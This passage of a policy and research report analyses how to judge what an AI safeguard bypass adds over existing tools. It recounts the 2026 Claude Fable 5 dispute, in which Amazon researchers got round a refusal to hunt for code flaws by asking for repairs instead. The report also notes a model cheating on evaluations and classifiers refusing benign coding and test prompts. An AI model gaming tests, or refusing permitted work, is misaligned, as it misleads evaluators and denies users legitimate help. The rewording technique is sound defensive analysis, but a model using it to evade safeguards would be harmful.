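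Testers should run the alternatives with their safeguards on and off. For an open-weight model, the result with safeguards off is usually the realistic one. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, and Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, hardly needed a bypass, since it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). For a well-protected commercial model, the result with safeguards off describes a tool that most attackers don't have.

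Evaluators also have to read the transcripts for signs of cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular caught the model doing this. A model that finds the answer in the test environment gets credit for a skill it may not have. If that model is the baseline, its inflated score will hide a real gain from the bypass.

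### Speed, cost, reliability and scale

A bypass can be useful to an attacker even if it only speeds up what an expert could already do. Suppose a software maker will fix a flaw in seven days. An expert who needs ten days to write an exploit would finish too late to use it, but a model that needs 12 hours would finish in time. Without the deadline, the model would seem to add nothing, because the expert would eventually succeed too.

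Cost can reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 with the bypassed model in the first example and $200 with the public model. At success rates of 27 and 25 percent, a successful attack costs about $3,700 on average with the bypassed model and $800 with the public one. A criminal willing to rob any of a thousand companies would do better with the public model. Someone who wants to break into one particular bank, and may get only one chance, would pay more for the extra two percentage points.

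Unreliable answers also reduce what a bypass adds. Anthropic gives a bypass a lower rating if an expert has to pick out the useful results, because the attacker then supplies the judgment that the model was supposed to replace. For example, if an expert needs two hours to check each suspected vulnerability, they spend an average of 40 hours per real flaw when 5 percent of the flaws a model reports are real, but only four hours when half are. Epoch AI thinks much of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may come from greater reliability, since the model can often confirm a flaw by building an exploit for it.

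Scale matters most when attackers are limited by a shortage of skilled people. A criminal group with one good hacker can attack only a few targets at once, but it can run hundreds of copies of a model. An estimate based on a single attempt doesn't account for the extra attacks those copies make possible. It is better to compare how many successful attacks the group could carry out in a month with each tool.

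Attackers who want secrecy are generally better off with open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor their use. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects an underground market to develop for hosted open-weight models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. Some attackers would then choose a slightly weaker model for its privacy, and a bypass that offered only a small gain on a benchmark would be of no use to them.

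### How good the alternatives are

Epoch AI's June 2026 review of Mythos Preview shows how to estimate a gain from public evidence. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

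Epoch found two reasons why sceptics could have thought the two models were about equally good. Many early comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Some also used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Harder benchmarks and the later version revealed a clear gap between them in exploit building.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Project Glasswing had just brought a surge of spending on this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several other AI tools when they tried Mythos Preview, and it found one minor vulnerability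 and raised four false alarms. In June, a bypass that unlocked exploit building at the level of Mythos Preview would therefore probably have added a lot to the tools already available, but one that unlocked only flaw-finding might not have.

The baseline has risen since then, mainly because of open-weight models. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of the lag in general ability, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a more recent one.

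| Estimate | Date | What it covers | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

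The table can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because the methods differ. AISI's own measurements suggest that it has shrunk, from 6–10 months for models released during most of 2025. Epoch's two figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind on cyber than in general, so using the 93-day figure as a baseline for a cyber bypass would probably overestimate their cyber skill.

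A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gain on a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's Zero Energy network. GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months later, did so in every completed run. That is a gain of 100 percentage points, whereas the same two months of progress would have brought no gain on a simple network scan. An assessor therefore has to test the task that the bypass unlocked.

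Tests of GLM-5.3 give a rough idea of what free models can now do. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of the firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open-weight model. Because a single success was enough to count, the result shows what the model can do with luck but gives little indication of how often it would succeed.

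*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more concrete test, on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for its security fixes before the fixes reach users, and an attacker can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. The researchers had GLM-5.3 try this on the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For all six, the model built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers described the task as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company hosting the model.

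So in October, a bypass that got Fable to attack Firefox in the same way would have added little to what GLM-5.3 could do, except perhaps speed or convenience. The $1,000 figure makes the free model look somewhat better than it was, because the team spent more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

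GLM-5.3 failed to compromise Chrome, even after the team spent about another $100,000 trying. A bypass that let an attacker break into Chrome might therefore be a large gain over existing tools. The researchers caution that better prompts or a newer open-weight model might succeed.

The best free model also changes quickly. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, though still well behind the strongest closed US models. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, from another Chinese developer, was better, and by mid-September it was ranking GLM-5.3 first. Kimi K3.1 Pro has come out since then. An assessment that used the best alternative in June would have been out of date by September.

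A large gain in capability does not always cause much harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from earlier that autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Lambert's reason was that GLM-5.3 had been freely available for over a month and little had visibly changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October." Lambert still largely defends the claim, though nervously, and points out that the Firefox attacker would also have to lure victims to the page. The October disclosures do not settle whether the claim is right, because defenders use these models too and somebody is often about to fix a disclosed flaw.

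### Trials with people

Most of the cyber tests above let a model work alone. To find out how much a model helps people, researchers run uplift trials that randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. These trials matter because a model can do well in a laboratory and still be of limited use to a real attacker. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos Preview a real technical advance but said the alarm went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects.

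The best-known uplift trials are in biology. In January 2024, OpenAI published one in which 50 biologists and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

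A later trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. About four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with about five with only the internet (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. None of the differences, including the one in completing the core sequence, was statistically significant.

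This is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, and a rise of 6 points would have nearly doubled the success rate.

The laboratory result seems to conflict with the AISI study in which AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The likeliest explanation is that AI helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out by hand. The odds figure also sounds larger than it may be. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the same ratio can mean very different gains:

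| Chance with the internet only | Chance with 4.7 times the odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 34% | 24 points |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |

None of these trials measures what a bypass adds today, because their comparison groups had only the internet. A trial that did would need three groups, one using the internet, one using the best open-weight model, and one using the bypassed model. It would also have to be quick, because the models tested in the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 are now far behind the best ones. Human trials are too small to detect a gain of two points, so they are most useful for checking whether a large gain on benchmarks also appears when people use the model.

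### From the open-model debate to company rules

Measuring a risk against existing tools became prominent in 2024, during a debate over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. Critics pointed to dangerous things the models could explain, and defenders replied that people could often find the same information with a search engine. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology. An assessor would estimate the existing risk and the strength of existing defences before looking for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had generally skipped some of these steps.

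In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also adopted marginal risk as its test. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, and recommended that the government monitor them and be ready to act. The argument against restrictions was easier to make then, because the best open-weight models could not build serious exploits by themselves. People now use GLM-5.3 as the existing tool when they measure what other models add.

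Developers have since put versions of the idea into their own safety frameworks, the documents that set out when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.) Their baselines differ:

| Company | What a model's help is measured against |
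|---|---|
| OpenAI, for biological and chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, for its most serious level | Everything else, since the model must "uniquely" enable the threat |

The first two baselines are fixed, and the third moves as better public models appear. In the invented example, the bypassed model gains 17 points over a fixed baseline, however many competitors are released. It gains 2 points over the moving baseline, and that gain would fall to zero as soon as another public model reached 27 percent. Anthropic uses a moving baseline to rate bypasses, so a model's ability to find the Log4Shell flaw no longer counts now that every scanner detects it.

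A moving baseline is useful for deciding how to respond to a single bypass, since fixing the bypass can remove only what it adds to existing tools. It is a poor way to decide whether a type of capability is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum notes that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice, which is a good reason to relax a rule. But a capability can also become commonplace among attackers while most defenders are still unprotected, and a moving baseline does not distinguish between these cases.

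Some frameworks go further and let a developer's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the protection around a model's files is adequate if, for example, it matches what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

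These conditions are sensible, but if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet the last condition by being more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both. A release like GLM-5.3 could start this process, since Anthropic describes it as having no meaningful safeguards. Even then, the release could justify removing safeguards only for skills that GLM-5.3 has, and not on a model that can take over networks that GLM-5.3 cannot.

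Open-weight models still lag the newest models by six or seven months on cyber, so Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in arguing that they have made restricting Mythos pointless. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a bypass of the newest model takes away some of that time.

### Problems with measuring against other tools

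Developers can cite each other's models to excuse leaving a bypass unfixed. Suppose attackers succeed 10 percent of the time without AI and 27 percent of the time with either of two bypassed models. Fixing only one model would change nothing, because attackers would switch to the other, but fixing both would cut the success rate by 17 percentage points. Comparing each model with the other is a reasonable way to judge what one company can achieve alone. A government can require both companies to act, so it should measure the gain from all comparable models together.

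Small increases can also add up without anyone objecting. If five releases in a row each add 3 percentage points, the attacker's chance of success rises from 10 to 25 percent, yet the developer can describe each increase as minor compared with the previous release. A fixed baseline shows the full 15-point rise. Assessors can report both the gain over the best current alternative and the gain over the tools available on a fixed earlier date. Reporting both takes little extra work, since the test already needs results for the alternatives.

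An alternative may itself be a model with safeguards, which some attackers may be unable to bypass. Suppose a competitor's model would give an attacker a 25 percent chance of success, but only one attacker in five can get past its safeguards. The others still have their unaided 10 percent chance, so the average is (0.2 × 25) + (0.8 × 10), or 13 percent. For someone who already has the bypass that gives 27 percent, the average gain is therefore 14 points, compared with the 2 points found by testing the competitor's model with its safeguards off. The 2-point figure is correct if the competitor's safeguards are so weak that everyone can get past them. Evaluators therefore need effort measurements from tests like FAR.AI's to set the baseline as well as to judge the bypass.

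A demonstration also shows only the least that a technique can do. Researchers who report a bypass often stop at a modest example, either because they have made their point or because going further would be dangerous or illegal. An example that another model can reproduce adds nothing, but the technique might still unlock much more. This limits what anyone can conclude from the model comparisons run on Amazon's findings about Fable 5. The remedy is to apply the same technique to harder tasks until it stops working, preferably with the developer's permission and in a closed environment.

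Measured results for the alternatives may also be too low, because a tester may not have got the best out of them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the limit on its token budget. Both terms in the capability-gain formula are therefore usually minimum estimates, and the true gain may be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on which model the testers underestimated more.

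Finally, the baseline can fall when a developer improves the safeguards on a commercial model, as happened for biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Capabilities in open-weight models largely stay public, since nobody can recall the copies. If another developer had dismissed a biology bypass of its own model because Grok gave the same help, that bypass would have become more serious once Grok 4.5 replaced the older version and no equally good alternative remained, even though the developer's own model had not changed.

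## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a bypass led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model already in public use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Much of the argument that followed was about capability gain. Anthropic said that weaker models could do everything the bypass had unlocked, while officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked something dangerous.

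### From release to suspension

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that models of this class "present significant risks," and it relied on Fable's safeguards to make a public release acceptable. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal bypass, though it had also warned that people would find narrower ones. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold access to Fable through its cloud business and advertised the model's "strong safeguards."

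Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

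Within two days of the launch, Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House, and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy brought it up on a call about something else. A source quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) says instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

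On Friday, senior officials met to discuss the model and then held three calls with Dario Amodei, who argued that this bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a broad one. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, and by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

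Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This made the order very quick to issue. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

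### What Amazon's researchers did

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic showed Moussouris the report privately before the order and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report.

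By this account, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. They first asked the models to review the code for security problems, and Fable declined. They then asked the models to repair the code, and Fable did. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether a patch works.

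Such a script is useful to an attacker because it usually has to trigger the flaw to show that the old version fails and the patched version holds. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, adds that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to search someone else's code. But Kahn notes that the technique, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock the abilities that made Mythos notable, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack without supervision.

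The published accounts differ slightly on what the model produced. On 12 June, Anthropic said the technique had identified a few minor flaws that were already known, and did not mention an exploit. On 30 June, it wrote that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. In *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Moussouris said people could turn the test scripts into a proof of concept "in a multistage process." It is therefore unclear how much of the demonstration was the model's work and how much was the researchers'. If the researchers had to supply the difficult part, the technique would be of little use to a beginner.

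Fable refused to look for the flaws when asked directly, but the researchers got much the same information by rewording the request. That makes it a bypass of the safeguards as they stood, even if the rule behind the refusal was bad. Moussouris denies that it was a bypass, because repairing code is what defenders need a model to do. Anthropic classes it as a minor bypass, confined to the safety margin.

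The exploit demonstration fits that description less well than the rest. Anthropic's July categories class exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for easy exploits. If the demonstration was a usable exploit, the bypass was more than minor under those rules, even if many other models could have written the same code. If it only triggered the flaw to check a patch, Anthropic's label is fair. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes the code in enough detail to tell which it was.

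### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic reran the report's tests on other models. It says many less capable ones found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

These results come from Anthropic, which was trying to get its main product back on sale. It did not say exactly what it asked the models or how many attempts each one needed, so some may have succeeded only once in many tries. It reported that "many" models found the flaws but that "every" model reproduced the demonstration, so some of the smaller models may have missed flaws that Fable found.

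The test material also limits the comparison. A publicly known flaw may be in a model's training data, so finding it may only show recall. Flaws newly planted in new code avoid this problem and are a better test of discovery, but they are only as hard to find as the researchers made them.

Even so, the main result is probably right. Anyone with Amazon's report could have repeated the comparison quickly, and the officials quoted at the time did not name a model that had failed it. Security professionals also wrote in an open letter that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could review code similarly. Apart from Moussouris, the signatories do not seem to have read the report, so they could vouch for what those models generally do but not for how they handle these particular flaws.

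### The officials' case

An administration official told Axios that Mythos had set the threshold for treating a model as a national security threat. Models below it were not threats, the official said, and any model at or above it had to go through the government first so that the government could prepare its own defences. Fable 5 was above the threshold, and only Anthropic's safeguards kept the public from using the full model. Officials were worried about what else the technique might give access to, so the fact that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws does not answer their concern.

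They also had reasons to take the warning seriously. Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown, both as an investor and as a seller of the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had consulted the NSA about the findings and felt it had "proof." The request that worked was ordinary, which suggested that attackers might soon find it too. Nobody could have known by Friday afternoon how far the technique went. Anthropic could restore a suspended service within days, but nobody could take back an exploit once an attacker had it.

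Officials were angriest about Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives more of the complaints, and Anthropic or people close to it dispute nearly all of them:

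| Question | Officials and sources close to them | Anthropic and sources close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic failed to "honor" a new executive order on AI and security | The government gave explicit approval (one source says only that it did not object) |
| What did officials ask for on 12 June? | To fix the bypass or withdraw the model, in hours of calls | To take both models down within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
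| How did Anthropic respond? | It said this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing | It explained why the bypass was minor, and never refused to resolve it |
| Was Chinese access a reason? | Partly, according to one source | The White House never raised it |

The complaint about the executive order is weak, because President Trump had signed it on 2 June, a week before the launch, and its scheme for sharing models with the government was voluntary. The complaint about Anthropic's attitude is stronger. Even by the company's own account, it spent the calls explaining why the bypass didn't matter. It already had Amazon's report and could have offered to block the technique temporarily while both sides tested it. But 90 minutes is too short for much testing, and officials who wanted a fix would have needed to say what they wanted fixed.

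The order also fit the stated problem poorly. A rule based on nationality doesn't stop an American criminal from using a bypass. The order even covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users didn't need a bypass because Anthropic had already given them looser safeguards. The order makes more sense as a response to foreign access. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear. A simpler explanation is that the Commerce Department used export law, which applies only to foreigners, because it was the fastest tool it had.

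In July, Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. He gave no results, so the public can't judge whether the evaluation went beyond the flaws in Amazon's report.

### The case for Anthropic and the defenders

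Moussouris's argument is that the capability can't be separated from its defensive use. Defenders find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and they need a model that helps with all three. The researchers' requests worked because they were defensive requests. To block them, Anthropic would have to make Fable worse at repairing code, and attackers would lose little, because other models would still do the same work. Moussouris expected foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. (On one test of exploit building, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the older Mythos Preview by September.)

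Many in the profession agreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the open letter, which had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models could not do defensive security research.

Anthropic's broader objection was that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. The evidence on bypasses supports this. Jassy had apparently taken a similar view, telling Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

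The officials would reply that their standard applied only to models above the Mythos bar, and that in mid-June only Anthropic had released one. This makes their position more consistent than Anthropic suggested. It also meant competitors would face the same treatment as soon as they caught up. On 26 June OpenAI said it had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

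Anthropic and its supporters disagreed about how dangerous the full model was. The open letter said that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks." Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Even a complete bypass of Fable would have added little if the letter was right, but it would have been very serious if Anthropic was right, and officials would then have had good reason to ask whether this was one. Epoch AI's review of the earlier Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's claim, at least for building exploits.

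Some arguments on both sides were irrelevant to the evidence. A source told Axios that the administration viewed the expert Anthropic had enlisted, whom Kahn identifies as Moussouris, as a "radical Democrat." An expert's politics do not refute a technical account, and Moussouris also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. A better reason for caution about the account is that Anthropic chose who would see the report, so no outside expert with a different view could check what Moussouris said about it.

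### What the report could and could not show

The flaws Fable found were too easy to support the conclusions that both sides drew from them. Suppose an official had thought there was a 20 percent chance that the technique unlocked Fable's full ability to find flaws, and an 80 percent chance that it unlocked only routine repairs. Fable was about equally likely to find the easy flaws in either case, so the official should still have thought the chance was 20 percent after reading the report.

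Anthropic's comparison does not lower that figure, but it shows that the flaws were easy, which explains why the result was uninformative. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" is therefore a fair description of what the researchers got out of Fable, but it does not show what someone else could have got by using the technique on harder code. Officials made the opposite mistake if they reasoned that the user must have Mythos-class abilities because the safeguards had failed and Fable was a Mythos-class model. A classifier can allow a request for a simple repair and still block one that leads towards a working exploit.

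One hard flaw would have been much more informative. Suppose Fable would find it 60 percent of the time if the technique unlocked everything, and 5 percent of the time if it unlocked only routine repairs. If Fable found the flaw, the official's estimate should have risen to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75,

or 75 percent. If Fable missed it, the estimate should have fallen to about 10 percent.

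Anthropic and Amazon even seem to agree on what such a test should measure. Anthropic says it wants to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, writes in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the guardrails' most important objective is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research." A test of that could have worked as follows:

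1. Choose about 20 unpublished flaws that Mythos 5 usually finds and other available models usually miss.
2. Use Amazon's technique to ask Fable 5 to repair the code, with its classifiers running and no hint about where the flaws are.
3. Give the same code and the same budget to Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.
4. For each flaw that Fable finds, use the technique to try for a working exploit, and record how much a person has to contribute.

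If Mythos 5 found 12 of the 20 and the best of the weaker models found 2, the possible results would be easy to tell apart:

| Fable 5 with the technique | What it would have meant |
|---|---|
| Finds about 2 flaws | The bypass was minor, as Anthropic said |
| Finds about 12, with no working exploits | The bypass unlocked a skill that Anthropic means to restrict |
| Finds about 12 and builds exploits for several | Officials were right to treat it as an emergency |

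Twenty flaws would have been enough because the gap between 2 and 12 is large. Anthropic had plenty of suitable flaws, since software maintainers had not yet patched most of those Mythos Preview found in the spring. It also had every model on the list except GPT-5.5 and Kimi, and it was already testing those two. A result near the middle would have been harder to interpret, and a reassuring one would have covered only this technique. But a test like this could have been finished in days, well within the 18 days the controls lasted. The tests Anthropic described used only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the government has not described any tests of its own in detail.

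### The lifting of the order and the new classifier

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

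Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

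The technical remedy was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, and that any output that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Herzog says Amazon's red team helped improve the protections.

The 99 percent figure applies to one technique. Programmers can ask for a repair in many ways, and Anthropic has not published a figure for variations on the request. Moussouris's prediction that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" now looks too strong, at least for that exact technique. Moussouris was right to predict that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

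Fable was already blocking many of its users' requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate the model before the suspension because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened every time. The new classifier also blocks some work that Anthropic considers harmless. Anthropic's July categories list "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities in code" as benign, and Amazon's researchers had asked for that in at least part of their test.

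Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's own comparison, could find the same flaws as in Amazon's report and write the same demonstration. A user who repeated Amazon's test after 1 July might therefore have received much the same help. The classifier adds protection only if the technique also worked on flaws that Opus can't find, which neither side had shown. It was a reasonable precaution against that possibility, but it inconvenienced programmers.

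Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." That could be true even though a bypass of the old safeguards had prompted the order, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious gap. But Anthropic's account of the verdict includes no measurements, and CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls and then withdrew them. The verdict is therefore better evidence that the dispute was over than that either side had been right.

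The rule that started the dispute no longer applies in Fable 5.1, which allows the kind of source-code review that Fable 5 had refused in Amazon's test.

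## Severity scales, reporting and response

When officials and Anthropic argued over Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no shared standard for rating how serious a bypass was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it.

Developers need such a scale because they don't expect to stop every bypass. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A severity scale tries to rate how hard the successful prompts are to find and how much harm they could do, which the proof does not show.

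### How the CJS scale works

Anthropic's draft scores a bypass technique on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the technique take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It adds nothing | It gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many types of attack |
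| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A technique that takes an experienced jailbreaker a day of retries each time, but produces exploits that few professionals could write, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

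The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: none or "informational" (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the multiple were five, one critical bypass would be as serious as 125 low ones. A company could then report half as many bypasses and still be worse off if those were more severe.

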